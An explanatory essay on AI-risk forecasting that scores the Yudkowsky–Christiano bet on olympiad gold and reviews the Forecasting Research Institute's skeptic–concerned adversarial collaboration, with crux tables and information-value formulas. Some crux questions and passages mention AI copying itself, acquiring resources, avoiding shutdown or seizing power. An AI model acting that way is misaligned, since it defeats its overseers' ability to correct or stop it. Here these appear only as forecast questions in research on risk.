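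This is a good argument about what people learned in July 2025, but it doesn't take away Yudkowsky's bit. He and Christiano made their forecasts in 2021, when no AI could do anything like this. Other systems had almost reached this level before the contest, which means only that the evidence arrived earlier. The prediction market had already put the chance of gold at 69 percent after AI reached silver standard in 2024.

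The easy problems matter more for the claim Christiano had really wanted to make. He was most confident that machines would fail on the hardest olympiad problems, and he made the bet about gold instead partly because he couldn't define "hardest" well. A former medallist warned in the comments that winning gold might not require solving the hardest problem, since a specialised program might have solved five of the 2015 problems without being close to solving the sixth. The 2025 models were general ones, but they also solved five problems and failed on the sixth. Christiano had separately given less than 4 percent to AI solving the hardest problem, which under his selection rule was the sixth that year. Yudkowsky had not given a number for that forecast, so neither of them gains or loses any bits from it.

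### A nearby forecast, not a test of the framings

The bet tested two people's views on theorem proving much more than it tested whether AI progress is smooth. To get from "progress is smooth" to 8 percent, Christiano had to make further assumptions about how hard the problems were and how much effort companies would make. Like the auxiliary assumptions in the consciousness experiments, he could drop these and keep his main view. Someone else who expected smooth progress might have said 30 percent. If half the people with that view had said 8 percent and half 30, their average would have been 19 percent, and the gold medal would have been slight evidence against Yudkowsky's view. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet in 2022 but expected that their reasons differed from his. When the bet ended, another commenter had lost track of what the underlying disagreement was.

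Progress toward the gold medal also doesn't look especially abrupt. AlphaProof solved four of the six problems in 2024, and general language models solved five a year later. The forum comment *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* claims that the result followed from a steady trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the research group METR. If so, the result fits Christiano's picture of AI better than his own forecast did. But the comment came after the result was known, when it is easy to pick a trend that fits. A reader who applied the same reasoning to another benchmark got a forecast that seemed too high.

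Christiano had suggested a better question during the original exchange, which was whether an AI that won gold would just reach that standard or go straight past the best humans and solve all six problems. He put the chance of six at about 20 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky would say at least 50. This question was much closer to the dispute about jumps, and it could have been scored on the same day. If Yudkowsky had agreed to 50 percent, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.80/0.50), or 0.68 bits, because the AI solved five problems. That would have cancelled about two-thirds of what he lost on the gold medal.

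## Skeptics and worried experts work together on AI risk

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a bet that would separate their views, but they could learn very little from the one they ended up with. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, organised a much larger search for cruxes in the debate over whether AI will destroy humanity this century. Twenty-two people worked on it for eight weeks, with moderators and a numerical measure of how good each crux was.

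The institute had already tried persuasion in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert there put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong record of accurate forecasts) put it at 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers thought the two sides hadn't talked enough, or that few of the experts could make the case for AI risk well. The 2023 project was designed partly to test those complaints.

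### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration between two groups of eleven people. The "skeptics" had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The "concerned" group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected each of them to put the chance above 10 percent.

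Both groups forecast the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They counted either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the best into questions, most of them about what will happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

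The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. In the bits used for the earlier forecasts, the gap between the medians narrowed from 8.4 to 7.7.

The discussions caused little of even that small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typo.

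Participants in other adversarial collaborations more often report some change in belief. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent said that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said that nobody had, and 41 percent gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". However, most of them could run an experiment together, which is impossible for questions about the year 2100.

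### What a crux is worth to one person

The institute wanted to rank cruxes by how much they would change someone's mind on average, so that a shocking but very unlikely event wouldn't automatically come top. It called this the value of information (VOI). Let U be the catastrophe and C the possible crux. The published figures match this formula:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

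KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

KL(q, p) = q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the number of bits by which a forecaster who says q can expect to beat one who says p, if q is right. (Rosenberg and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, which changes the unit but not the rankings.)

In one of their examples, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25 percent and has a crux with a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, the participant will lower the risk to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7 percent. These average back to the starting point:

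0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 25.0

The expected rise and fall have to cancel out, because someone who expected to end up lower on average should already have lowered their forecast. But the participant still expects to move an average of 7.5 points in one direction or the other, given a 20 percent chance of falling 18.8 points and an 80 percent chance of rising 4.7.

The formula gives this crux a value of 0.042 bits. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would give the same person 0.81 bits, so the crux is about 5 percent as informative as the oracle. That percentage was typical for each concerned participant's best question. For the skeptics, the typical figure was nearly 10 percent, but of a much smaller total. Someone who is already 99.9 percent sure there will be no catastrophe would learn only 0.011 bits from the oracle, on average.

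A forecast of 0.1 percent also limits how much a person can expect to change their mind. They can't consistently believe there is more than a 10 percent chance that their forecast will be 1 percent or higher in 2030, since that possibility alone would raise the average of their expected forecasts above 0.1 percent. The skeptics were therefore bound to find few strong cruxes, however open-minded they were.

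This table shows the groups' median answers to some of the questions. Before considering any crux, the median skeptic put the risk at 0.1 percent and the median concerned participant at 25 percent.

| By 2030 | Skeptics: chance of this | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of this | Concerned: risk if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 25% | 25% |
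| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
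| AI causes two separate events with large, increasing numbers of deaths | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |

Some popular topics were not useful as cruxes. The median participant in each group wouldn't change their forecast if US economic growth averaged 4 percent, if the government required tests of AI systems before their release, or if AI became a partisan issue.

The answers about risk are fragile, though. In the last row, the concerned group's median falls to 17 percent if AI has killed many people, presumably because some of them expected governments to react. When the same group spent ten minutes on an earlier version of that question, its median rose to 37 percent.

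### Whether a crux brings two people together

A question can matter a great deal to both sides and still leave them as far apart as before. The institute's other measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), is how much less two people will disagree, on average, once they know the answer. It starts from what each would gain in bits by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right. For two people with forecasts a and b, the sum of these gains simplifies to

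D = (a − b) × log₂(odds of a / odds of b)

and the value of discrimination is

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C happens + P(not C) × D if it doesn't]

A negative value means the answer should increase their disagreement. The two people usually also disagree about P(C), so the institute combines their odds using the geometric mean.

The best shared crux was the question about METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. It was the strongest for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions. The median pair for this question was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both aliases). Blake gave the finding a 15 percent chance and Yael gave it 31.5 percent, which combine to 22.2 percent.

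| | Combined chance | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap in points | D in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.64 |
| METR finds the abilities | 22.2% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 2.31 |
| It doesn't | 77.8% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 1.33 |

The average of the last two values of D is 1.55 bits, about 5 percent less than the current value. Rosenberg and colleagues report a 5.35 percent reduction and apply it to the gap in points, which narrows from 22.7 to 21.48. Averaging the gaps directly gives 21.7. Either way, the best crux from two months of work should narrow the gap by about one point.

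Even that point depends on whose probability we use. With Yael's 31.5 percent, the expected gap is still 22.7, because the possible changes in Yael's forecast cancel out and Blake's forecast hardly changes. With Blake's 15 percent, it is 20.9. The crux should bring them together only if Yael is too confident that METR will find these abilities. If the abilities do appear, Yael will have been less surprised than Blake, and the two will be further apart than before.

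Rosenberg and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of a nearly perfect shared crux. Alice puts the risk at 1 percent and Bob at 40 percent, but both would say 90 percent if AI transformed the economy by 2030 and less than 1 percent if it didn't. Alice gives that transformation a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent. They disagree only about whether it will happen, so finding out would remove over 99 percent of their disagreement.

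The real participants had almost the opposite problem with a question about economic growth, which asked whether the world economy will grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43 percent and the skeptics' was 2 percent, and the lowest concerned forecast was above the highest skeptical one. The question separates the two groups' views of the economy very well, since such growth would provide 4.4 bits of evidence for the concerned group's view. But ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw rapid growth as evidence that people can control powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign of dangerous AI to come. The concerned group split six to five on this. The result could therefore show which side was right about growth but leave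 both unsure what to conclude about the risk.

### Waiting for one's own side to change its mind

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The skeptics would raise their median tenfold if the superforecasters became much more worried. The concerned group would lower its estimate from 25 to 6 percent if three of five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, halved theirs.

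Each group trusted the other's authorities less than its own. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their forecast whatever those researchers concluded. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". This made the question the most divisive of all. The median pair should disagree about 10 percent more once they know the answer, mainly because the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and the concerned participant would become more worried if they don't.

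Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants mostly treat their peers as a source of information. If someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind by 2030, they have probably seen surprising evidence. Relying on peers this way is reasonable for one person, but it doesn't work for a whole group, because someone has to react to the evidence first. It is also a poor way to test an idea, because asking whether colleagues have changed their minds doesn't show what kind of evidence would count, as a question about AI's abilities does.

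The study can't rule out conformity, the less flattering explanation. Researchers could test for it by giving participants the new evidence with and without their peers' reactions.

### Four explanations for the lack of agreement

The collaboration provides fairly good evidence against the complaint that the two sides in the tournament hadn't understood each other. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and each group's summary of the other's case closely resembled what the other group had written. The skeptics had also read a series of essays on why AI could be important and questioned experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. If exposure to the arguments were enough to change their minds, they should have moved more than 0.02 points.

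However, summarising an argument is easier than seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them. Nobody ran a harder test of understanding, in which independent judges would try to tell real skeptics from concerned participants imitating them.

Different expectations about the next few years explain little of the groups' disagreement about 2100. The groups disagreed about many of the short-term questions, but no single answer would bring their forecasts for 2100 much closer together. A combination of answers might, but the institute never asked how people would react if METR found dangerous abilities, an AI swung an election and superforecasters became alarmed, all within a few years. Because these events are related, their separate effects on the forecasts can't simply be added up.

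The longer term explains much more. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90 percent for the skeptics and 88 percent for the concerned. But when asked when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Skeptics expected the last few tasks to take a long time, as they have for self-driving cars, and thought AI would be slow to gain physical abilities. Participants also forecast a wider set of bad outcomes, which included the loss of half the population and a severe drop in well-being:

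| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(These are medians for separate questions, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

This is the closest the groups came to agreeing, but the agreement is weak. The wider set mixes very different outcomes, and the medians for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 were still 12 percent and 0.02 percent. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, and several participants said that even their forecasts for 2100 were rough guesses.

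The remaining explanation is that the groups reason differently about everything, not just AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments, which one of them called "thought experiments not evidence". The concerned group was more willing to follow an argument through several steps.

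The crux forecasts give some support to this last difference. An accepted theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's median forecast from 25 to 2 percent and leave the skeptics' unchanged. The skeptics' 0.1 percent still had room to fall, since they would halve it if investment in AI collapsed. They would worry more if AI showed dangerous abilities or killed people. But experts chosen by the concerned group would judge the theoretical solution, so the skeptics may have distrusted the judges more than the theory. Even four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing goals such as acquiring resources would hardly change either group's forecast, partly because participants thought such examples were easy to produce.

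Skeptics argued that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, and that multiplying their probabilities gives a small number. A concerned participant used the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion, replying that "non-extinction looks conjunctive" too, because many things must go right for us to survive.

Multiplication may also explain why the search for cruxes failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires six independent steps. Someone who gives each step a 76 percent chance gives the catastrophe a 19 percent chance, and someone who gives each step 33 percent ends up at 0.13 percent. These totals are close to the groups' final medians. If both people learn that one step has happened, the first person's estimate rises to 25 percent and the second's to only 0.4 percent. They disagree moderately about all six steps, so there is no single large disagreement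 to find, much as one would expect from Gregory Lewis's objection to double crux.

The dispute seems to be mostly about how soon AI will far surpass people and what goals it will then have. How much weight each side gives to theory is hard to separate from this, because nobody has observed such an AI and the case for expecting one soon is itself a long theoretical argument. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to find out whether the same people trust theory in other debates, and whether those who do are more accurate. Until someone checks, the difference in reasoning is a plausible reading of what the participants wrote, but nobody has shown that it causes the dispute.

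### Who took part, and what counted as a catastrophe

Twenty-two people are too few to establish much about skeptics or AI experts in general. The order of most of the cruxes in the rankings could also be due to chance. The institute chose people at the two ends of the debate, so the study doesn't show how someone who put the risk at 3 percent would react to the same arguments. The groups differed in profession as well as opinion, since most of the skeptics were generalist forecasters. A preference for real-world evidence could come from training in forecasting and have little to do with AI.

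Recruitment is a further concern because Open Philanthropy, which had funded MIRI, also paid for this study. Its staff recommended or approved members of the concerned group, suggested reading for the skeptics, and took part in one of the expert sessions. This made sense as a response to the complaint that the tournament's experts couldn't present the case well, but it let a funder with a known position help decide who would represent that position. The concerned group's 25 percent is therefore the view of people a worried funder considered good advocates, and we shouldn't treat it as the opinion of AI experts. The choice probably didn't keep the skeptics from changing their views, since they were facing the other side's preferred team.

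The definition of catastrophe was so narrow that it excluded AI seizing power and leaving a hundred million people alive under its control. A reader of the institute's summary agreed with the concerned group about very bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely. The definition explains only part of the gap between the two groups. When participants forecast the chance of AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the medians were 1 percent for the skeptics and 32 percent for the concerned group.

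The best shared crux has a similar problem. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that one of the crux's criteria is much harder for the largest models to meet than the rest of the criteria, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers. A model could be dangerous in most of the ways the participants had in mind and still fail that criterion, so the skeptics and the concerned group might disagree about whether the crux had happened.

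### Short-term forecasts so far

Most of the collaboration's questions run to the end of 2030, but many of the tournament's had earlier deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Overall, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate.

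This gives neither group much reason to defer to the other. It is also better evidence about the skeptics, who all came from the tournament, than about the concerned group, which the institute recruited separately. An average across four subjects can also hide a difference on one of them. The superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' date was about ten years too late and the experts' about five.

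The bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano showed that one early result on a mathematics contest is a poor guide to who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes that the answers due in 2030 will be more useful. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a plan to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have systematically different views on long-term risks. If they do, outsiders will have some reason to prefer those people's forecasts for 2100, though accuracy over eight years may not carry over to eighty.

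Researchers have begun to ask what would follow from particular AI test results. In a pilot with the institute, METR (2025) gave 8 experts and 10 superforecasters several hypothetical results from tests of AI models. The participants forecast how likely each result would make a rapid acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI that does its own research, and how that acceleration would affect society. These events could happen much sooner than 2100, so it may be possible to score the forecasts while the participants still remember their reasons.
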